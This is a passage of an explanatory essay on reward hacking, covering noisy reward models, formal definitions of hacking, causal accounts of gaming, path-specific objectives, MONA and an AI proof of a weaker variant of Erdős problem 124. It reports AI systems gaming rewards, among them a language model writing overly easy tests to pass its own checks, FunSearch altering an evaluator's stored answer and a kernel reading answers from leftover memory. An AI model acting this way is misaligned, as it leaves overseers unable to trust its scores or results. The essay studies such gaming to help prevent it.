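The chosen answer's score is twice its true value, but the choice is still a good one. A random answer would be worth 0 on average, and a perfect judge could have done no better than 2.51. The chosen answer is worse than average only once in 101 times. Nothing exploited a weakness in the reward model. The score is too high because the top-scoring answer tends to be both good and overrated by chance.

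Searching through more answers improves the one selected, but it also widens the gap between its score and its true value. With 10,000 answers, the selected one scores about 5.45 and has a true value of about 2.72. Anyone who took a growing gap as a sign of gaming would stop the search while it was still improving the answer.

Someone who knows the variances can also remove the gap by halving every score. The ranking stays the same, so the same answer wins, but its score no longer overestimates its true value on average. *Embedded Agency* sums up this fix as "just use Bayes!" and describes the regressional kind as the easiest to beat.

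The proxy-outcome test classifies this example correctly as long as the required outcome is something like an answer clearly better than average. If someone instead defines the outcome as an answer worth 3.55, because that was its score, the test classifies ordinary noise as gaming. The required outcome should therefore be based on what people need, never on the score.

### Why the gold score fell

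This kind of noise can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. According to their formula, an answer with a higher proxy score always has a higher expected gold score, so the gold score should have kept rising, though more slowly than the proxy score.

They attribute most of the fall to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like those in the proxy's training data, and the relation between proxy and gold weakens. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy gives longer answers higher scores. Beyond some point extra length no longer helps, but the proxy score keeps rising. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers even where a short one would have been better. That makes the explanation plausible, though the experiment didn't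 isolate this cause from others.

Noise alone can also produce a decline if large errors are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same model, in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. They find only a weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors are normally distributed. They find a strong form when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal. Among the highest-scoring options, a higher score then goes with a lower value.

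If the errors in the 100 answers instead come from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, the largest error is typically around 46, while hardly any answer has a value above 3. The answer with the largest error wins, and its value is only about 0.06 on average. Choosing from 10 answers would have given a better result, because there would have been fewer chances of an enormous error.

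In this example, the answer gets a very high score but is ordinary, and searching harder makes things worse. The cause is chance error in the measurement, although the result looks just like an exploit. The result would count as gaming under the proxy-outcome test if people wanted a clearly better answer, because the test doesn't depend on where the error came from.

### What more comparisons buy

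Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They repeated the experiment with newer and larger models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached.

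This peak grew slowly, with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. √(log *M*) rises by only 40 percent between 600 comparisons and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks. Log *M* without the square root accounted for 99.0 percent, and it fitted slightly better than the square root when the researchers added realistic noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The square root had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

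Aouad and colleagues also derive the rule from a model much like the 100 answers above, in which true rewards are normally distributed and the system learns about them only through comparisons. They prove that the gain over the original policy can't be more than

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in braces sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, raising the limit takes more data rather than more optimisation. Developers should therefore let *K* grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

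The theorem explains why the gold score stops rising, but not why it falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. Selecting more strongly by such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward, but a real reward model has no such guarantee. Aouad and colleagues also didn't use human preferences, and they replaced reinforcement learning with a calculation that reweights the original model's answers.

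### Rival definitions of reward hacking

Formal definitions of reward hacking differ on whether it requires a gap, a decline or something else. Three cases show the differences. The first is the noisy reward model with normal errors, whose top answer scores 3.55 but is worth 1.77. The second is incompetence, such as a failed training run that leaves a language model writing answers with low proxy and gold scores. The third is an exploit, where the tuned model's answers have very high proxy scores but are worse than the original model's.

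*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if some change of policy would raise one and lower the other. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

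If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's reward are an unhackable pair, at least when each policy always cleans the same rooms. The pair becomes hackable if policies can be random. A policy with a 90 percent chance of cleaning only the attic earns an average of 0.9 from the proxy and is worth an average of 0.9 to the owner. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

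Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. Practically every real proxy is therefore hackable, including the harmless noisy one. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative. It is meant to establish when optimising a proxy could make things worse, and a strict standard is reasonable for that purpose.

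Hackability is much less useful for judging what a system has already done. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that a pair can be hackable whether a particular policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. They propose measuring harm against two reference points: the value people would get if nobody deployed the system, and the usually far lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In their toy example, these values are about 7.8 and 0. A system that reduces the value to 3.9 is halfway to catastrophe, while one that knocks over a vase reduces it only slightly.

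*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking by the results of optimisation. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as the language model before tuning or ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the reference policy gets. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as rewarding the exact opposite of what one wants. The comparison with the reference policy keeps a merely mediocre result from counting as hacking.

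One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. But the self-driving cars can also raise the average speed by blocking highway on-ramps, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

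This definition handles noise well. Choosing the noisy reward model's top answer isn't hacking, because that answer is worth 1.77 and a random one is worth 0. Tuning a language model past its peak isn't hacking either, as long as the model stays better than it was originally.

Incompetence is harder to classify because the answer depends on how the condition for hacking is worded. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, summarise the condition as being met when optimising the proxy leaves a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. A failed training run would meet this condition. Marklund and colleagues' summary also requires the policy to do better than the reference policy on the proxy, so the same run would not count as hacking. Their version seems closer to what people mean by the term.

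The definition also misses some cases where the intended outcome is absent. The CoastRunners boat was hacking if the reference policy is a human player who finishes the race, but not if it is an untrained agent that never finishes, because the boat did no worse than that agent. If finishing is all that matters, the definition doesn't even apply to such an agent, because a true reward that is always zero can't be correlated with anything. Marklund and colleagues likewise object that anyone can choose the reference policy freely and that the definition doesn't distinguish a slightly worse result from a disastrous one.

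The correlation also doesn't determine whether optimisation is safe, because a harmless proxy and a terrible one can have the same correlation with the true reward before optimisation. Liu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward, given the correlation and how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. In the example with normal errors, the correlation is 0.71. By their formula, this guarantees an improvement only when the proxy picks the best of about 12 answers or fewer. For the best of 100, the formula allows a true value as low as −2.86, although the value is 1.77 when the errors are independent.

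Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, defines reward hacking more simply, as occurring when the proxy is much higher than the true reward for some action in some situation. Read literally, this definition concerns only the reward function, so it can be met before anyone has trained an agent. Noise easily meets it, because among many answers a few will have large errors. Doubling every proxy score does too, even though that changes no decision.

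The definition can also miss a real exploit. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, many cases of reward hacking arise because people misjudge how small rewards add up over time. For example, an agent in a race can exploit its reward by looping through the same checkpoints, even if no single checkpoint is worth much more than it should be.

| Definition | Noise: scores 3.55, worth 1.77 | Incompetence: low on both | Exploit: high proxy, worse than before tuning |
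|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-outcome test | Success, if people wanted a better answer than average | Honest failure | Gaming |
| Skalse and colleagues | Hackable | No verdict on the policy | Hackable |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Not hacking | Depends on the wording | Hacking |
| Singha | Hacking, if the error counts as large | Depends on the reward, not the policy | Usually hacking |

On these cases, the proxy-outcome test does about as well as Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. It doesn't need a reference policy, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good enough answer, which is much like choosing a reference policy.

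### Scoring the answer again

Researchers can look up the gold score in the experiments, but there is none in practice, so the obvious check is to score the result again with a different measure.

In the example with normal errors, suppose a second reward model also has errors with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the first model's. The second model will give the winning answer about 1.77 on average, because the answer wasn't chosen for being overrated by that model. An answer that won by exploiting the first model would score about what it is really worth, which might be zero or less. The second score will usually be lower than the first in either case, so the test is whether the answer is still good enough, not whether its score dropped.

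The check gets weaker if the two models' errors are correlated. The second score averages 2.66 when the correlation is 0.5, and 3.55 again when it is 1. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models are substantially correlated. Two models trained on the same comparisons will probably share many mistakes, so the second model has to be built independently of the first.

Repeating the first measure can't reveal an error that every repetition shares. Suppose human raters score an answer, and each rating is the sum of the answer's value, a random error that varies between raters, and a fixed error that all raters share, such as a liking for long answers. The average of 100 ratings has a tenth of the random error of a single rating, but all of the fixed error. If the answer is worth 0 and the fixed error is 3, the average will be very close to 3, and more ratings will only make people more confident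 in that wrong number.

| Why the first score was high | Same measure again | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is good | Stays high | High |
| Random error | Falls | Low |
| Fixed error | Stays high | Low |

Using both checks can therefore distinguish an unlucky measurement from an exploit, which the proxy-outcome test can't do by itself. A high score that disappears when someone repeats the measurement was noise, but one that persists while an independent measure stays low points to a fixed error, which an optimiser can exploit repeatedly. For example, a kernel that read the correct answer from leftover memory would presumably have looked just as fast on every run.

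A reward model complicates this distinction because it normally scores a given answer the same way every time. The tornado answer had the highest proxy score among 100, 300 and 1,000 candidates, at 0.8968 each time. Rescoring an answer with the same model therefore doesn't reduce the error in its score, even though the error may vary randomly between answers. Removing even the random part requires a new model trained on new data.

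Singha tries to detect unreliable scores through disagreement. The method reduces the reward wherever value estimates or raters disagree, and it cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in simple grid environments. It relies on the error in a reward being small when the disagreement is small. This is reasonable for random errors and for unfamiliar situations in which models guess differently. But if all the models and raters share a mistake, they won't disagree, so the method would not reduce the reward.

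Fresh human labels can help where more judgments from similar models would not. Developers can stop partway through tuning, collect new human comparisons of the answers the model now gives, and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that doing this in *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same in every round. This recovers some of the decline but doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

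Using a second measure to choose the answer, instead of to check it afterwards, improves the choice but means neither reward model can serve as an independent check. If one picks the best of the 100 answers by the average of two independent scores, the winner is worth about 2.05 instead of 1.77, but its average score is about 3.07, which is again too high.

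## Job applicants, a hiring score and the causal definition of gaming

Measuring an answer a second time can show that its first score was too high, but not why. Some researchers define gaming by the cause of a higher score. They draw a graph of causes and effects to work out whether whatever raised the score also improved the outcome.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) explain the idea with job applicants. A software company filters applicants with a program that scores them partly on their contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. Some applicants realise this and contribute more, which raises their scores. The company would like to know whether contributing more also makes them better engineers.

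An applicant can raise her hiring score by contributing more. If skilled engineers tend to contribute more but contributing doesn't teach them anything, her skill stays the same, and Miller and colleagues call this gaming. If people learn by contributing, her skill rises too, and they call it improvement.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The company could be in either of these situations:

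- Skill causes contributions: skill → contributions → score
- Contributions cause skill: skill ← contributions → score

Each node also has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and some noise, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. Let *Y* be an applicant's skill and *X* her contributions, both relative to the average applicant. If skill causes contributions, the equations might be

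*Y* := *U*
*X* := *Y* + *V*

where *U* and *V* are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign := works as it does in many programming languages: the right side determines the left side, and never the reverse.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. An applicant who decides to raise her contributions to 2 units above average, whatever her skill, replaces the equation for *X* with *X* := 2. Her skill stays the same, because *X* doesn't appear in the equation for *Y*.

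By contrast, among applicants observed to have *X* = 2 without having tried to influence the score, the average skill is 1, because half of the variation in contributions comes from skill. The company is therefore right to treat contributions as evidence of skill, at least until applicants learn that contributions affect their score.

Now suppose that contributions cause skill, with the equations

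*X* := *V*′
*Y* := *X*/2 + *U*′

where *V*′ has variance 2 and *U*′ has variance ½. Skill and contributions have the same averages, variances and correlation as before, so the company's records of past applicants would look exactly the same. But an applicant who raises her contributions by 2 now gains 1 unit of skill. However many old records the company has, they can't tell it which situation it is in.

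### Improvement as an average change

Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a scoring rule *f* brings about as

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after people respond to *f*] − E[*Y*],

where E is the average over everyone who faces the score. They assume that each person makes whatever change gives her the highest score after subtracting the cost of the change. To find *Y* after the response, one keeps each person's noise terms fixed, sets the features she would change to their new values, and computes what her skill would then be. If *I*(*f*) is positive, the score encourages improvement. If it is zero or negative, the score encourages gaming.

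If every applicant adds 2 units of contributions, *I*(*f*) is 0 when skill causes contributions and 1 when contributions cause skill.

If a score is the same for everyone, nobody has a reason to respond to it, so *I*(*f*) is 0. Taken literally, the formula counts this as gaming, although nobody has done anything. Miller and colleagues' informal description avoids this odd result because it requires the response to change the score.

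The formula also differs from the proxy-outcome test in a way that matters more. It measures whether the outcome got better, while the test asks whether the outcome is good enough. Suppose the job requires a skill of 2:

- An applicant raises her skill from 0 to 1 by contributing, and the company hires her for her score. Miller and colleagues would call this improvement. Under the proxy-outcome test it is gaming, because the company has hired someone who can't do the job.
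- An applicant with a skill of 3 pads her record with trivial contributions. Miller and colleagues would call this gaming. Under the proxy-outcome test it is a success, because the company wanted a good engineer and got one.

A company should care about applicants' level of skill when choosing whom to hire, but about the change in their skill when deciding what to reward, and so what applicants will spend their free time on.

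### A score based only on an effect of skill

One might guess that a score encourages gaming whenever it uses only features that don't cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues disprove this with an example that has three equations:

*X* := *U*₁
*Y* := *X* + *U*₂
*Z* := *Y* + *U*₃

In the graph *X* → *Y* → *Z*, we can think of *X* as practice, *Y* as skill and *Z* as contributions. The score is *f*(*z*) = *z*, so it depends only on contributions, which are an effect of skill and not a cause of it.

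An applicant can change her practice by *a* and her contributions by *b*. The cost is ½(*C*₁₁*a*² + 2*C*₁₂*ab* + *C*₂₂*b*²), where the four entries of a symmetric matrix *C* describe how hard the changes are. Let the two diagonal entries be 1.25 and the off-diagonal entry be *c*. The applicant then maximises

*b* − (0.625*a*² + *cab* + 0.625*b*²).

At the maximum, small changes to *a* or *b* make no difference, which gives two equations: 1.25*a* + *cb* = 0 and *ca* + 1.25*b* = 1. If *c* is 0.75 or −0.75, the solution is *a* = −*c* and *b* = 1.25. Skill changes by as much as practice does, so *I*(*f*) = −*c*.

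| Cost matrix | Change in practice | Change in skill | Change in score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal 1.25, *c* = −0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +1.25 | Improvement |
| Identity matrix (diagonal 1, *c* = 0) | 0 | 0 | +1 | Gaming |
| Diagonal 1.25, *c* = +0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 | Gaming |

When *c* is negative, practising and contributing together takes less effort than doing them separately, perhaps because an applicant can practise on the project she contributes to. When *c* is positive, each makes the other harder, perhaps because they compete for the same evenings. She then contributes more and practises less, so she ends up with a higher score and less skill. The scoring rule is the same in all three cases, so the company can't judge the rule without knowing how much effort practising and contributing take.

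The result also depends on Miller and colleagues' assumption that the applicant sets *Z* directly. This replaces the equation *Z* := *Y* + *U*₃ and removes the arrow from skill to contributions, so extra skill has no effect on her score. With *c* = −0.75, she practises only because practice makes contributing easier.

In *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) prefer to model a change as an amount added to the existing equation, so that changing one variable still affects those downstream of it. The equation becomes *Z* := *Y* + *U*₃ + *b*, and practice raises the score by raising skill. With the same cost matrices applied to these additions, skill rises by 2 when *c* = −0.75, by 1 with the identity matrix, and by 0.5 when *c* = +0.75. Two of the three verdicts change from gaming to improvement, although the arrows in the graph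 are the same.

### The route to the reward

Gaming can also be defined as behaviour that influences the reward along a path in the causal graph that bypasses the outcome. This definition looks at which path raised the score instead of measuring the change in the outcome. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain reward hacking in chatbots this way in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. The reward model should respond to the features of an answer that make people prefer it, but irrelevant features, such as length or flattery, also affect the reward.

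For the robot arm that flipped the brick, the graph is:

```
                  ┌→ brick gripped and lifted ─┐
arm's movements ──┤                            ├→ height of bottom face → reward
                  └→ brick turned over ────────┘
```

The agent used the lower path instead of the upper one the designers had in mind. The flip is gaming whether we judge it by what changed or by the path, because it raised the reward without lifting the brick, and the lower path doesn't pass through lifting.

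The two definitions disagree when a response improves the outcome but raises the score by a causal path that doesn't run through the outcome. In Miller and colleagues' example with *c* = −0.75, the applicant's skill rises by 0.75, so the definition based on the change in the outcome counts her response as improvement. The definition based on the path counts it as gaming, because all of the increase in her score comes from setting her contributions directly.

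In other cases, only part of the increase in the score comes from a better outcome. Yan and colleagues consider a score that depends only on an effect of the outcome, where each unit of outcome adds α units to that effect. People can divide a fixed amount of effort between improving the outcome's cause and raising the effect directly, and each change takes effort equal to its square. They raise their score the most by making the change to the cause α times as large as the change to the effect. The share of the increase that passes through the outcome is then α²/(1 + α²), which is 90 percent if α is 3 and 10 percent if α is ⅓. The outcome improves in both cases, so a definition of gaming based on causal paths needs some rule for how much of the increase can bypass the outcome before it counts as gaming.

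Yan and colleagues conclude from this that an effect of the outcome can be worth rewarding if people can't easily change it without improving the outcome. Their example is recommendation letters for PhD applicants. Becoming a better researcher may be the easiest way to get a good letter, even though the letter itself doesn't make anyone better at research.

The path definition works less well for scores that measure a cause of the outcome. If contributions build skill and the company scores contributions, the graph is skill ← contributions → score. No path to the score passes through skill, so every increase in the score would count as gaming, even though each contribution makes the applicant more skilled. The arm's grasping reward has the same problem if the intended outcome is a stacked brick. Lifting the brick is a step toward the stack rather than a result of it, so even a perfect grip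 earns the reward along a path that doesn't pass through the stack. Shaping rewards usually measure steps like this, so the path definition suits them poorly.

Under both definitions, an unusual method is not gaming if it raises the score by improving the outcome. An applicant might become a good programmer by spending a year automating her model railway, and then contribute a lot to other people's projects. Her score rises because her skill has risen. Similarly, AlphaGo's moves could affect its reward only through the result of the game, so Move 37 was not gaming, however strange it looked.

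### Removing the incentive along one path

If an agent games its reward along a particular path, designers can try to train it so that it gains nothing by using that path. To find such paths, they use causal influence diagrams, causal graphs that mark some nodes as the agent's decisions and others as its rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the basic rule that an agent, however capable, can have a reason to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Being on such a path doesn't guarantee that the agent has a reason to influence the variable, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another.

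Everitt and colleagues use the rule to study reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, for example by changing the code. They distinguish this from gaming an intact reward function. By their definition, FunSearch would have been tampering when it altered the evaluator's stored answer.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) deals with the "delicate" parts of an environment. These are hard to write a reward for, and an agent can easily do harm by deliberately influencing them. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

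Their simplest illustration is a small simulated world with an ice-cream cone. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it reaches the cone by the short path, and 1 if it takes the long path and arrives after the ice cream has melted. A person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward but clears the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets the reward of 10.

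A path-specific objective stops the agent from gaining reward by changing the person's position. It scores each action by the reward the agent would have received if the delicate part of the world had developed as it would under some default action. Here, each action is scored as if the person stayed on the path. The short path then earns nothing, whether or not the agent pushes, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the scoring starts with the person already off the path, and the agent takes the short path.

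In such a simple world the designers could just penalise pushing. With a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's plan would earn −1. Farquhar and colleagues intend path-specific objectives for cases where nobody knows how to set the penalty, such as a recommendation system that can change what its users like.

They tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. With a path-specific objective, the users' preferences drifted less, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Some drift remained, but even recommending articles at random caused some. The method removes the agent's incentive to change people's preferences, but the agent may still change them as a side effect.

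Someone also has to choose the default action. Beyond a single step, the designers can't in general calculate the effect along one path from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions.

The method would probably not have prevented the flipped brick. The designers have to know that a path exists before they can remove it, and a team that had thought of the flip could simply have measured the height from a different point.

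### MONA and the tests that were too easy

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), describe a method that doesn't require designers to know the path in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so it can reinforce an early action that makes a later reward easier to game. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to give this approval without seeing what the action leads to.

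In the causal diagram, this removes every path from an action through later events to later rewards. The agent still has a reason to influence its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

In one experiment, the team trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote tests based on a description of the problem and received a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and received a reward for passing its own tests. The first reward did not require the tests to cover the whole problem.

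With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. In some sets, every test had the same right answer. For example, if the problem is to recognise prime numbers and none of the tests uses a prime, a program that always answers "no" will pass. The model earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards and wrote programs that did better on those tests.

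Both methods used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each ten times, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited writing tests with the reward for passing them. The experiment was somewhat artificial. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they believe this affected what it learned.

MONA doesn't prevent gaming that takes only one step. The model could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. The overseer's approval also has to be independent of results. In another experiment, when the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model continued the task, the agent learned to game the reward through the copy.

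Removing every path through later events also removes good paths. The team says that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because human experts didn't foresee its value. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have disapproved. MONA therefore prevents some gaming but also some unexpected successes, and the team didn't recommend that tradeoff for the systems of 2025.

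### Blocking a path inside the reward model

Yang and colleagues try to block the unwanted path inside the reward model, without changing the agent's training. They split the model's internal description of an answer into two parts and compute the reward from only one of them. A second predictor estimates the reward from the other part, and training changes the description to make those estimates inaccurate. They want the part left out of the reward to hold irrelevant features such as length.

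To test this, they put an irrelevant phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", in front of 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to both kinds equally often, so it no longer indicated which answer was preferred. Compared with models trained on unaltered data, a standard reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by 11.4 percentage points, and their model's fell by 1.7.

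It isn't obvious why the method worked so well. The phrase predicted which answer people preferred in the training data, and nothing in those data marked it as irrelevant, so the part of the description that produces the reward could have kept it. One possible explanation is that training also penalises that part for holding more information than it needs. An earlier model with a similar penalty, but without the split, lost 4.0 points, so the penalty may account for much of the gain. If so, the method would be less reliable when an irrelevant feature predicts the labels well enough to outweigh the penalty.

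### Someone has to choose the outcome

A causal graph doesn't settle what people want. The arm that moved the table got its reward along the path

arm's movements → table slides → block at the target's coordinates → reward.

Whether this path bypasses the outcome depends on which we call the outcome, the block's position in the room or its place on the table.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they judge gaming mainly from the decision maker's point of view, and that the word "gaming" usually expresses the moral judgement of whoever runs the system. An applicant who pads her record may think that counting contributions was a silly way to choose engineers.

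Drawing the graph at least requires people to state the outcome separately from the measure and say how they think the two are connected. This can expose a bad assumption. For example, an employer may reward punctuality because they believe it makes people more productive, but Miller and colleagues point out that the evidence suggests otherwise. The reward may still be working as intended if the employer only wants people to arrive on time.

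### Causes that nobody observes

Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, object that people usually can't set an observable feature directly and instead change something unobserved that affects it. A student can raise an exam score by studying or by paying someone else to take the exam. The college sees the same score either way, so it is "sometimes meaningless" to ask whether the score is a causal feature.

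This is a good objection to sorting features into causal and non-causal ones. Miller and colleagues had already found that this sorting doesn't determine whether a score encourages gaming, but the objection also applies to their formula for *I*(*f*), which sets a feature to a new value without specifying how the person achieved it. If studying makes the student more qualified and hiring an impostor doesn't, setting her exam score to 90 has no single effect on her qualification.

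One answer is to add studying and impersonation to the graph as separate nodes. The definition then works as before, though the college may be unable to tell which one a student changed. Xie and colleagues instead classify the action itself. In their model, an unqualified person either tries to improve, which succeeds with some probability, or manipulates, which the decision maker detects with some probability. If these two probabilities add up to at least 1, a higher passing mark always makes people more likely to manipulate.

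Their model also includes people who try to improve and fail. For example, a student might study hard and get a slightly better score without becoming qualified. A definition based only on the change in the outcome counts this as gaming, although she only studied. Xie and colleagues call this case failed improvement. The proxy-outcome test has the same problem if the slightly better score gets her admitted, because it doesn't take into account what she was trying to do.

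### Finding out which way the arrows point

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design scores that encourage improvement can also work out the direction of cause and effect. Suppose we know that two quantities are directly connected but not which one causes the other. We ask the designer for a score that improves the second when people can change only the first. If the first causes the second, such a score exists, provided that some change to the first would improve the second. If the second causes the first, no score can work, so the designer has to report failure. We learn from the designer's answer which quantity is the cause, and we can recover the whole causal graph by repeating the question for every connection.

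Records of past behaviour generally can't determine these directions, as the two sets of equations for skill and contributions showed, so no method can reliably design good incentives from such records alone. Miller and colleagues add that these findings are "not hardness results per se", because there are other ways to learn about causes, such as running experiments.

The experiments can be easy to run on a simulated robot. The designers of the brick task could have turned the brick over and checked whether the reward changed, but only if they had thought to try it. A company can't run the same kind of experiment on its applicants, because it can't set their skill to a chosen value.

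The company can, however, change the score and see how people respond. Yan and colleagues show that this is enough to recover the causal graph under certain assumptions about what it costs people to change their features. The company rewards one feature in each round, so it needs as many rounds as there are features. If all the effects and costs are linear, it doesn't need the graph to find the best available trade-offs between predicting the outcome accurately and improving it. In hiring, though, a single round could take years, because the company has to wait to see how good its new engineers are.

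Yan and colleagues also assume that no unobserved quantity affects two of the quantities in the graph. This assumption excludes the exam that Xie and colleagues describe, where studying affects both the score and the student's qualification but the college can't see who studied.

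## A proof of the statement as written

A correct proof may answer a different question from the one somebody meant to ask. This can happen even though mathematicians can see the whole proof and a computer can check every step, whereas the college in the last example can't see whether a student studied for her exam.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs, on problem 124, and it produced a machine-checked proof. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) reports that Harmonic,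 the company behind Aristotle, announced a formal proof of problem 124, but the article itself calls the result a proof of "a variant".

Bloom explained the difference in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on a forum for users of the proof-checking software Lean. Aristotle's proof was correct, and Erdős had asked the question it answered. But he had also asked a harder version, which the proof did not appear to address.

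### The number 1

If all the digits of a number in base 3 are 0 or 1, the number is a sum of different powers of 3. For example, 111 in base 3 is 9 + 3 + 1, or 13. Problem 124 is about adding one such number from each of several different bases, all at least 3. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written this way if the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, total at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, because ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. With them, one can write 20 as 9 + 4 + 7.

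Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives both versions as formal statements:

- **Easier version:** every power of each base is available, starting with 1. Erdős asked this in two problem collections from 1997.
- **Harder version:** only the powers from *dᵏ* upwards are available, where *k* can be any whole number from 1, and the bases have no common divisor greater than 1. Erdős asked this with Burr, Graham and Li in 1996.

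Allowing the number 1 makes the problem easy. We can list all the available powers in increasing order, including repeats. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. By Brown's criterion, if such a list starts with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of the terms before it by more than 1, every positive whole number can be made by adding terms from the list.

The list always satisfies Brown's criterion. Let *P* be the next power on the list. For each base *d*, the powers already listed add up to (*dᵐ* − 1)/(*d* − 1), where *dᵐ* is the first power of *d* not yet listed. Since *dᵐ* is at least *P*, this sum is at least (*P* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, so the sums for all the bases total at least *P* − 1, as the criterion requires.

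Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts with 3, so it fails immediately. The numbers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 cannot be made from it, and there are more gaps at 15, 17, 18, 21, 22 and 24. The harder question is whether such gaps eventually stop for every suitable set of bases and every *k*. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's page still listed this version as a conjecture.

The condition on common divisors matters only when the 1s are missing. The bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 satisfy the condition on fractions, but their powers from *d* upwards are all even, so they cannot add up to an odd number.

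### What Lean checks

A person writes the statement in Lean's formal language, and a person or an AI system supplies a proof in the same language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules and a few standard axioms, so, as with the methods for multiplying matrices, nobody has to trust the system that found the proof.

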